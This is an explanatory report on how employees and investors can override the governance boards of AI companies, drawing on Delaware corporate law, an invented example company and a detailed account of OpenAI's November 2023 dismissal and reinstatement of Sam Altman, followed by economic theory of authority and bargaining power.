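# How employees and investors can overturn the governance board of an AI company

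## What the board of an AI company controls, and who can oppose it

A few companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have given a small group of people the power to put a public purpose ahead of profit. The best-known examples are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic. The group, which may be a board of directors, a trust or a charitable foundation, is meant to restrain the business when profit conflicts with the stated purpose. At both companies, that purpose is roughly that AI should benefit humanity. These groups have strong powers on paper, but using them is harder. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Company law and startup finance help explain how a board can lose in this way.

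### The ordinary board

A corporation's shareholders do not run its business. Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. The board decides by majority vote. Directors usually work part-time and meet only a few times a year, so they leave the daily work to officers, especially the chief executive.

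Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director at any time, with or without a reason. Directors cannot remove one another. An article on the legal news site Mondaq traces a recent restatement of that rule to *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 Delaware decision. In a young technology company, the shareholders are largely venture capital firms, which buy stakes in risky businesses hoping that one or two will pay for the rest. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how these firms insist on board seats as a condition of investing and often end up with most of the votes. They then use the board to influence budgets, pay, the choice of senior managers and any sale of the company.

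Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally in someone else's interest. In an ordinary Delaware company, they owe it to the stockholders. According to Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, directors must seek the highest long-term value for stockholders, and may look after staff, customers or the public only as a means to that end. In practice this leaves directors wide discretion, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that delays a dangerous product can plausibly argue that a disaster would have cost the stockholders more, and Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, thinks the fear of lawsuits over such decisions is largely overstated. The people who can vote out an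 ordinary board constrain it more than this duty does.

The board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. Most other questions reach the directors as proposals that management has prepared. The directors can reject a budget or a merger, but they depend on the same managers for information and to carry out any alternative. Replacing the chief executive is the one major decision they can make without that person's help. Delaware judges protect this power. *Gorman v. Salamone*, a report by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a 2015 case in which the court struck down a company bylaw that let stockholders remove officers, because it interfered with one of the directors' "most important functions". A company's founding charter can still give stockholders that right if it does so expressly. Dismissing the chief executive achieves something only if a competent successor will take the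 job and the staff will work for that successor.

### Boards that no shareholder elects

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe the same duties of care and loyalty, but to the charity's purposes. Unless the charter provides for voting members, the directors choose their own successors, and no one outside the board can vote them out. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating board.

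Typically, only the directors themselves and the state attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) can sue to enforce the duties of a charity's board, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Delaware does not extend that right even to donors. Supervision of a nonprofit board therefore rests on one public office, which has many other charities to watch and relies mainly on litigation. This protects the directors from investors, but it also means that they have no group of voters whose support they can point to in a fight.

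A charity cannot sell shares in itself, which makes it hard to raise the large sums that AI development requires. OpenAI began as a charity funded by donations. When donations ran short, it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. Investors in a structure like this own a share of the profits but have no vote on the board.

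A public benefit corporation, or PBC, departs less from the ordinary corporate form. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, and its charter names one or more public benefits. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. Delaware has allowed the form since 2013, but a court there first ruled directly on the directors' duties on July 29, 2026, in a case about a student-loan company called MPower Financing. The company was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a rescue that would raise two lenders' holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. When directors of an ordinary company sell control of it, they must get the best price they reasonably can. Simmerman, Greecher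 and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court held that directors of a PBC must balance all three interests even in such a sale. The court dismissed the claims.

PBC status gives a board that wants to put safety first little beyond legal protection. A director meets the duty to balance profit and mission if the decision is informed and disinterested, and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. This protects directors whether they sacrifice profit for the mission or the mission for profit. Only stockholders, not the public, can sue over that balance, and in a private company only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares. Most importantly, stockholders still elect the board after a company becomes a PBC, unless the charter creates a special arrangement.

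### What the company cannot do without

People can oppose a board formally through votes and lawsuits, or informally by withholding, or threatening to withhold, what an AI company needs to keep operating.

An AI company needs researchers, and few people can do the work. Startups pay such people partly in shares because, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, scarce staff can demand high pay, a startup has too little cash to meet the demand, and banks seldom lend to a business with such an uncertain future. The shares usually vest, meaning that an employee earns them gradually by staying. If a grant of 4,800 shares vests monthly over four years, an employee who leaves after eighteen months keeps 1,800 and forfeits 3,000.

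Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company remains private, because no stock exchange lists them. The usual route is a tender offer, in which an investor agrees to buy shares from existing holders, mostly employees, at a set price and within a set period. In February 2024 OpenAI completed such a sale to the venture firm Thrive Capital. The price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so an employee's holding was worth about 2.8 times as much. But employees aren't paid until the sale closes, and a sudden fight among the company's leaders would give the buyer an obvious reason to withdraw before then.

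Shares also change what employees want from the board. Employees who earn only a salary have reason to prefer a stable employer to a daring one, but those whose wealth is mostly unsold shares gain a great deal if a bold commercial plan succeeds. If the company fails, a skilled AI researcher can find another job quickly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholder" for an employee or supplier who is hard to replace and also holds a large stake in future profits. These incentives do not establish what any particular employee was thinking, since people also follow leaders they admire or defend work they believe in.

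The second need is computing capacity. Training and running a large model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and most AI startups rent them from a big technology company. In 2023 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, and observers believed that a substantial part of its investment was credits for its own cloud service. An investor that also supplies computing capacity has more ways to press a board than one that only holds the same number of shares.

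Developing models costs more than most young AI companies earn, so they return to investors repeatedly. Fried and Reiter (2026), citing Weiss, note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that investors who provide money in stages can use each stage to press the company to give safety a lower priority. Companies also have a commercial reason to release models early. Brian Israel of Anthropic told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market early, while its safety researchers gain confidence from a longer period of testing. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension". If the board sides with the researchers, investors and employees who own shares bear the cost of the delay.

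### Mission boards and capture

In this report, a mission board is a board, trust or foundation with the power to put a stated purpose ahead of investors' returns. Fried and Reiter write about a narrower group, people who can override investors and whom investors did not choose. They call them "self-appointed mission guardians" and "agents without principals". By their count, only three companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have had both profit-seeking investors and guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with those investors from the start. The clothing company Patagonia also has a mission-minded owner, but it has no outside investors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, according to Fried and Reiter's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. At Anthropic, a trust elects directors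 through a special class of shares.

Capture here means that parties with a financial stake defeat or replace a mission board, so that its legal powers no longer serve its purpose. A board is not captured if its directors change their minds because staff have shown them better evidence, or if new people join it but its powers still serve the mission. The definition applies whether or not the old board was wise. Fried and Reiter think people usually worry that guardians will give in to investors and overlook a second danger, that guardians who answer to nobody may act rashly and damage the mission themselves. Scholars dispute whether "capture" is a fair word for the best-known case.

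The defeat of a mission board tends to follow a pattern, illustrated here by an invented company called Larkfield. Larkfield develops AI models. A charity controls it, and the charity's five directors choose their own successors. Investors have just valued the company at $30 billion. Its 500 employees together own a tenth of it, an average of $6 million each, and a tender offer at that valuation is due to open next month. One cloud company supplies all of Larkfield's computing and owns a fifth of its shares.

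1. The board acts against the chief executive or against commercial plans. Larkfield's directors learn that the chief executive has scheduled a release before the safety tests finish. They postpone it. She promises customers the old date anyway, and the directors dismiss her by four votes to one.

2. Staff and investors object. The buyer in the tender offer had based its price on the release, and it suspends the purchase. Four hundred employees sign a letter demanding the chief executive's return. Some want their money, some are loyal to her, and some honestly think the directors have misjudged the risk.

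3. An outside party offers the staff a home. The cloud company hires the dismissed chief executive and promises a job to anyone who follows her, with new shares to replace the old. Before this, each employee who left would have forfeited unvested shares and scattered to a different employer. Now they can leave together at little cost, and the threat in the letter becomes believable.

4. The board's alternatives collapse. The two managers who could run the company decline to do so. Recruiting a new research staff would take years, and no investor will pay for it while the present one is packing. Other cloud suppliers have no capacity to spare until spring. The directors still control the models, the name and the bank account, but they have nobody to put them to use. They also face an awkward question about the mission itself: if everyone leaves, the same people will build the same systems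 at the cloud company, where no mission board exists. Weiss makes the general point that even overseers whose interests match society's perfectly might yield if the alternative is to watch the company fail, to society's detriment.

5. The board's members are replaced. No shareholder has the right to remove Larkfield's directors, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would take far longer than the company has. The change therefore needs the directors' own consent. They elect successors whom the staff and the cloud company will accept, and then they resign.

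Every step in that last exchange is lawful, and the charity has the same powers over Larkfield as it had a week earlier. The outcome counts as capture if the new directors would not stop a release that failed its safety tests because they expect the staff to walk out again. The charter would still give them the power to stop it, but they would not use it. If they would still stop such a release, the mission remains protected even though the old board has lost its seats.

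## OpenAI, November 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive and loses

On paper, OpenAI's six board members were well protected in November 2023. No shareholder could vote them out, and they appear to have owed the company's investors no duty. Both protections came from OpenAI's 2019 reorganization, which was meant to let it take outside money without giving up control.

### The 2019 structure

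Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations soon fell short. Ilya Sutskever, another founder and later the chief scientist, told a court in 2026 that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft was willing to put in $1 billion.

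To take investors' money, the board moved the operating business and all of its staff into a new for-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Fried and Reiter report that Microsoft came to hold a reported 49% of the LLC and committed up to $13 billion, and that a holding company owned the other 51%. The charity, the employees and other investors had stakes in the holding company. The charity controlled the holding company through a subsidiary, and the charity's directors had full control of the LLC.

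Investors and employees could collect only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the charity would receive any profits beyond that. If the multiple were 20, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $200 million. A cap like this matters only if the company does extremely well. Below the cap, OpenAI's investors wanted growth for the same reasons as any other investors.

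OpenAI warned every investor in writing that they might lose their money and that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. It advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be difficult to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Microsoft and several venture firms invested anyway.

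Holden Karnofsky, a director at the time, objected that the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. They report that notes from the meeting show him voting against it. The official minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

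Most of the directors had no financial stake in the outcome. Only a minority of the board was allowed to hold a financial interest, and Fried and Reiter think the directors owned little equity, if any. Sutskever, an employee as well as a director, was an exception. He testified that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

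### Four votes out of six

By the autumn of 2023 several directors had left and the board was down to six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive who had founded the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. A majority took four votes and Brockman was Altman's ally, so the three outsiders could remove Altman only if Sutskever joined them.

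Much of the evidence about how he came to do so comes from a lawsuit. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had deceived him about turning the charity into a business, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025. In excerpts from *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not exactly planned it, because most of the board was friendly with Altman and removing him did not seem feasible until the run of departures.

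Sutskever took his complaints to the three outside directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who asked him for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to the three directors, in an email that disappeared after reading. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

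The four were not closely allied. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised its rival Anthropic, and Altman clashed with her over it. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman he supported her removal from the board. A few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

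### Friday and Saturday

At noon on Friday, November 17, the four directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They left Brockman out of the call, and he resigned in protest the same day. According to one report that Fried and Reiter cite, the directors had already removed him from the board and demoted him.

The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him. It did not say publicly what he had been less than candid about. It appointed Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, as interim chief executive.

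Microsoft, with 49% of the company and billions of dollars committed to it, got a few minutes' notice. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", and that a director should have called him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. He called the board's conduct "amateur city". When he tried to find out from board members what specifically had led to the decision, Courthouse News reports, he could not get a clear answer and came away thinking there might have been some "jealousies".

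Microsoft publicly stood by OpenAI and its new leadership that Friday, but privately it pressed hard for Altman's return. The venture investors, led by Thrive Capital, also pressed hard for it, as did OpenAI's senior managers, who negotiated with the board alongside Altman. Altman worked from his house in San Francisco, where, he told The New Yorker, he set up a "sort of government-in-exile". He recalled telling people to relax, but he also said his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. In one call, according to people who were on it, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality." During his brief removal, he texted Murati to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad," in an exchange that Fortune (2026) says became one of the most mocked exhibits of the trial.

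OpenAI's executives and the board argued over whether the board could let the company collapse. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of breaching their duties and told them it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Fried and Reiter, who take the exchange from the New York Times, do not name the director. Sutskever named Toner in testimony that appears to describe the same meeting. He said the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and put it even more directly than that.

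Her answer was a defensible reading of the mission. The charity existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and that purpose does not require OpenAI to survive. Sutskever allowed that the answer could be yes in some extreme case, though for him it was "definitely" no that weekend. But the board needed the cooperation of the executives in that room, and she had just told them that the board might accept the end of their company.

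The directors looked for a way to keep the company going without Altman. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020. They were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He is the main public source for these details and he opposed the merger, so his account of who favoured it most deserves some caution.

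### Sunday: a new chief executive and a job offer

By Sunday, November 19, the negotiations over Altman's return had failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the livestreaming site Twitch. The four directors told employees in a memo that they stood by the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

Within hours, Nadella responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Published timelines put the announcement on different days because it came late on Sunday in California and around 3 a.m. on Monday in New York. Reuters describes a plan to also hire other OpenAI employees through a new subsidiary.

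Nadella said at the trial that he made the offer because he feared staff would follow Brockman out en masse. He also wanted to reassure customers who relied on OpenAI's technology, and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or going to Google or to Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. On this account, he was guarding against a break-up that had already begun and may not have meant to threaten the board. The offer was still a threat to the board because it gave every OpenAI employee somewhere to go.

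The offer was less attractive to OpenAI's other investors. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote on Monday morning that the venture firms were perhaps the biggest losers. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive had put in hundreds of millions of dollars, and their stakes might become worthless. Vinod Khosla had said that his firm would back a new company under Altman and Brockman, but it could not do so if they joined Microsoft. Microsoft could lose too, because it had built OpenAI's models into its office software and sold them to its cloud customers. If OpenAI's staff left, the company might be unable to honour those contracts. So even after the announcement, most of the investors would do better if Altman returned to OpenAI.

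### Monday: the letter

On November 20 OpenAI's employees circulated a letter to the board. The signatories, including Murati, said they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. They also complained that the board had never clearly explained why it dismissed him. Shontell reported, without naming a source, that she understood one of the venture firms had helped draft the letter. Even if that is true, it would not explain why hundreds of people chose to sign.

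Published signature counts differ because people kept signing. In an article that appeared at 11:39 on Monday morning, New York time, Shontell put the total at over 500 of about 700 employees. Fried and Reiter give 700 of 770 for the same day. Other press reports gave totals of about 650, 730 and 743. The first would fit between the two dated counts, and the other two would fit after them. Reported workforce sizes also differ because early reports used a round figure of 700. By the highest count, all but 27 of the 770 employees had signed.

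Many of those employees were waiting to be paid for their shares. Thrive Capital, possibly with other buyers, had offered to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, nearly three times the earlier $29 billion. The offer was to run until the beginning of December, and no one had been paid yet. Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead without Altman back at OpenAI". Altman returned, and the sale closed in February 2024 at a reported valuation of $80 billion.

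Sutskever changed sides on the same day. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he signed the letter, thereby threatening to quit unless the board, including himself, resigned. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported this by mid-morning in New York. The dismissal had needed four votes out of six. After Altman and Brockman left, the board had four members, including Sutskever, who now wanted the decision reversed.

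Sutskever later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). He had badly misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected "to feel strongly either way" about the firing. He had also stayed off the internet for most of the weekend, so at first he did not know about Microsoft's plan. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had worried about losing his equity that Saturday. Sutskever said no, and his own lawyer instructed him not to reveal what it had been worth. His denial is hard to test, but both the motive he gave and his financial interest were reasons to sign.

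### Tuesday and Wednesday: the settlement

The board held out for roughly two more days. The bargaining was partly over who would replace the directors. Musk's lawyer showed the jury text messages from the weekend after the firing in which Altman, Nadella and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, discussed names for a new board that would suit all three. Taylor was one of the names, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, a press account of Altman's testimony. The lawyer used the messages to question whether the nonprofit's board could really hire and fire OpenAI's executives. Altman replied that he had needed reassurance about the board before he would return, and that the same directors who had fired him appointed the new members and rehired him.

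Both descriptions can be true. The old directors cast the votes, as the charity's rules required, and Sutskever voted for the reinstatement. But the dismissed chief executive and the largest investor had already been discussing which new directors they would accept.

On Wednesday, November 22, the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive, though he did not regain his board seat at that point. All the remaining directors except D'Angelo would step down. The next section explains why four directors with complete legal control agreed to this, by looking at what each side could do without the other.

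### Why the board dismissed him

The board never published a full explanation for the firing, and people close to the events still disagree about the reason. The directors' own account is about Altman's honesty. Soon after the firing, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that it "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust" (Fortune, 2023). At the trial she said there was no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight.

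Many reporters at the time described the dismissal as a fight over safety, with a cautious faction trying to slow down a chief executive who was in a hurry to sell products. Fried and Reiter similarly think the board acted at least partly because it believed Altman was releasing products too fast and too secretively, which could create safety risks. There was certainly friction over safety inside the company. OpenAI had promised 20% of its existing computing power to a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work on keeping very advanced AI under control. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

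These two accounts are closer than Toner's remark makes them sound. Several of the incidents that have come out concern a product release or a safety check, and in each the complaint is that Altman withheld or misstated something:

- The board found out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT only after it had happened, Fried and Reiter note, citing the Wall Street Journal.
- Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. McCauley heard of it from an employee who stopped her as she left a meeting, and The New Yorker reports that Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings.
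- Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism.

Part-time directors learn about such matters mostly from the chief executive. If they can't believe him, they can't supervise safety, whatever they think of the particular product. Sutskever made a similar connection at the trial, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. The directors also had a grievance about their own authority. Before becoming chief executive, Altman had agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever ever both thought it necessary. Brockman calls the pact informal and says Altman proposed it. The New Yorker reports that when the board later learned of the pact, the directors were alarmed that their chief executive had in effect appointed his own board.

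Others saw the dismissal as a personal quarrel, which fits Nadella's remark about jealousies and the dispute over Toner's paper. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may simply have disliked Altman, and add that people often do not know even their own motives.

OpenAI's new board commissioned an outside review from the law firm WilmerHale, overseen by a special committee that included two new directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. The firm's lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. They found that "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the dismissal, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). When OpenAI announced the result in March 2024, Taylor said the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

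The finding supports Toner's account over the one about a fight between safety and profit. But either side can be at fault for a breakdown in trust, and outsiders cannot check the firm's reasoning, because it reported its findings to directors orally and OpenAI released no report. The New Yorker found that many current and former employees were shocked at how little the company disclosed. Its reporters also wrote that the inquiry kept to narrow questions about possible crimes. Altman told them he believed every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that the doubts could lead to another investigation. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said in his deposition that he had no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had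 been too removed from the process to judge the inquiry itself.

### What sworn testimony added

Sworn testimony made the complaints about Altman more credible and the board's handling of them look worse. Three of the people who worked most closely with him, or supervised him, described the same kind of conduct. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever stood by his memo. A former director who had voted for the dismissal spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026).

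Sutskever's testimony is somewhat more credible because it ran against his financial interest. By May 2026 he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, yet he told a jury that its chief executive had a habit of lying. However, he had left OpenAI to found a competing company.

These witnesses are less independent of one another than they look. In his deposition, Sutskever agreed that many sections of the memo rested on what Murati had told him. He accused Altman of lying to her about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed to go before the safety board, but he had not spoken to Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The memo's claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier positions also came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked them with the people involved because, he said, it "didn't occur to me".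 Murati later testified herself, so the court heard first-hand some of what the directors had heard second-hand, but it came from the same source.

Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other employees, but he did not know whether they did. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

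The memo is a long list of small incidents. The New Yorker's reporters, who also reviewed notes that Dario Amodei kept while he was at OpenAI, found no single decisive piece of evidence in either set of papers, but "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase that Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) also quotes. This bears on how the board lost, because such a case can be sound and still be very hard to explain to 770 worried employees over a weekend. It was especially hard here because most of the evidence came from one executive, who had not agreed to be named and had signed the letter against the board by Monday.

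The court did not decide whether the directors had good grounds to dismiss Altman in 2023, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's turn from charity to business. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found against Musk, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports.

### Who left and who arrived

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats in the settlement. Sutskever stayed at the company until May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*) and then founded Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he left because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati also left in 2024 and now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Fried and Reiter count Sutskever and Murati among the executives who were reportedly most concerned about safety, and conclude that the board's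 attempt to make OpenAI safer may well have made it less safe.

D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat. Taylor and Summers joined him on a new three-member board, with Taylor as chair. In March 2024, Altman regained his seat and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, joined the board. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By then, OpenAI had completed another reorganization, which kept the nonprofit in control.

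OpenAI also gave Microsoft the right to appoint a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote.

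## Legal authority and bargaining power

When OpenAI's employees circulated their letter on Monday, November 20, the board had the same legal powers as on the Friday before. The directors could appoint any chief executive they liked and refuse to resign, but they could not make anyone come to work. Legal authority is the right to decide under a charter, contract or statute, while bargaining power is the ability to get one's way by withholding something the organization cannot replace. Economists and political scientists have studied how far one can exist without the other, and their work makes the outcome at OpenAI look less strange.

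### Why the right to decide may not bring control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include a board and its managers. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes the one he prefers, and she approves it because she might choose something worse on her own.

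Suppose a board has a 20% chance of learning enough to make a decision and the managers have an 80% chance. The board then makes its own choice 20% of the time. The managers get their choice when they are informed and the board is not, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), even though the board has the right to decide in every case. In the remaining 16%, nobody knows enough to act.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that informs itself gets its way. OpenAI's directors did roughly that in the autumn of 2023, when they asked for evidence about Altman, read it and overruled him. The model doesn't cover the employees' threat to quit that followed, because it leaves out the option of quitting. The subordinate never needs that option, since no decision the superior makes leaves him worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that quitting would naturally enter the model if the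 superior's choice could impose a substantial loss on him. Altman's dismissal threatened employees with such a loss, because many were about to sell their shares. The economist Herbert Simon, whose 1951 definition of authority they quote, held that a worker accepts a boss's orders only within an "area of acceptance", and the dismissal fell outside that area for most of OpenAI's staff.

Ownership might seem a firmer basis for control. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) assume that an owner's only right is to keep other people from using an asset. Workers who need the asset to be productive will then try to please whoever owns it. In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a rich passenger. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef would have to split the 240 with both the skipper and the passenger. He would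 get only 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht and skippers are easy to replace, the chef learns it because he splits the 240 only with the passenger and gets 120.

The chef's dependence on the owner rests on Hart and Moore's assumption that "there are no other yachts cruising nearby". If there were another yacht nearby, the chef could cook there, and the owner would gain much less from the right to shut him out of the galley. OpenAI's board could likewise shut employees out of its offices, code and trained models, but it could not own the employees. Moore (1991), in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, starts from the fact that nobody can buy or sell human capital, so one person influences another by controlling physical things. The strength of that influence depends on how much the other person needs those particular things.

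*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that power can also come from controlling access to a critical resource. The resource need not be something a court could assign to an owner. Their paper *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* gives the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients followed him, because they were used to working with him and would have achieved much less without him. The investors still owned the agency, but it had lost a sizeable part of its business. Rajan and Zingales think such departures became easier as outside finance became plentiful, because a team that breaks away can buy its own equipment.

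### When a threat to leave works

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplies the usual vocabulary for these conflicts. Unhappy members of an organization can leave (exit) or demand changes (voice), and loyalty leads some who could leave to stay and complain instead. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* examines later attempts to formalize these ideas. In those models, a threat to leave succeeds when people would lose less by leaving than they would gain from the concession they want, and when the other side would rather concede than lose them. The Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market, met both conditions. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could take its money abroad.

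OpenAI's employees combined voice with a threat of exit, and Microsoft's job offer strengthened the threat by making it easier to leave. Schoppa objects to the formal models, in which only people who can leave easily have power. He argues that people with no way out can also be powerful, because they have every reason to organize, and that the weakest are those who can leave but would lose a lot by doing so. OpenAI's employees were in roughly that position on Friday, when leaving still meant giving up their unvested shares.

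### People, computing, money and rights

OpenAI needed four things that other parties could withhold, and they could do so at very different speeds.

Employees could withhold their work within days, while replacing them would have taken the board far longer and been expensive. Two weeks after the crisis, Asplund's *OpenAI governance by force* estimated that technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash. It also estimated that an engineer with two years at the company would have about $8 million of profit-sharing units to sell in the planned tender offer. These are an investment-research firm's estimates, not company figures.

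Microsoft could withhold computing capacity from OpenAI almost at once. The Next Web reports that when Microsoft invested in 2023, it was the only cloud provider for OpenAI's models and had the exclusive right to resell them through Azure, its cloud service. A sudden cut-off would therefore have hurt Microsoft too, since its Azure customers would have lost the same models. Refusing to supply more capacity would have harmed those customers less, but it would still have hindered OpenAI, which trains ever larger models.

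This dependence has since loosened. In a later statement about the partnership, OpenAI said it could commit to additional computing elsewhere, including through Stargate, a programme to build very large data centres. A second supplier makes it easier for a board to defy the first, but helps it less against its own staff, because any company with enough chips to supply OpenAI may also have enough for OpenAI's researchers to work there instead.

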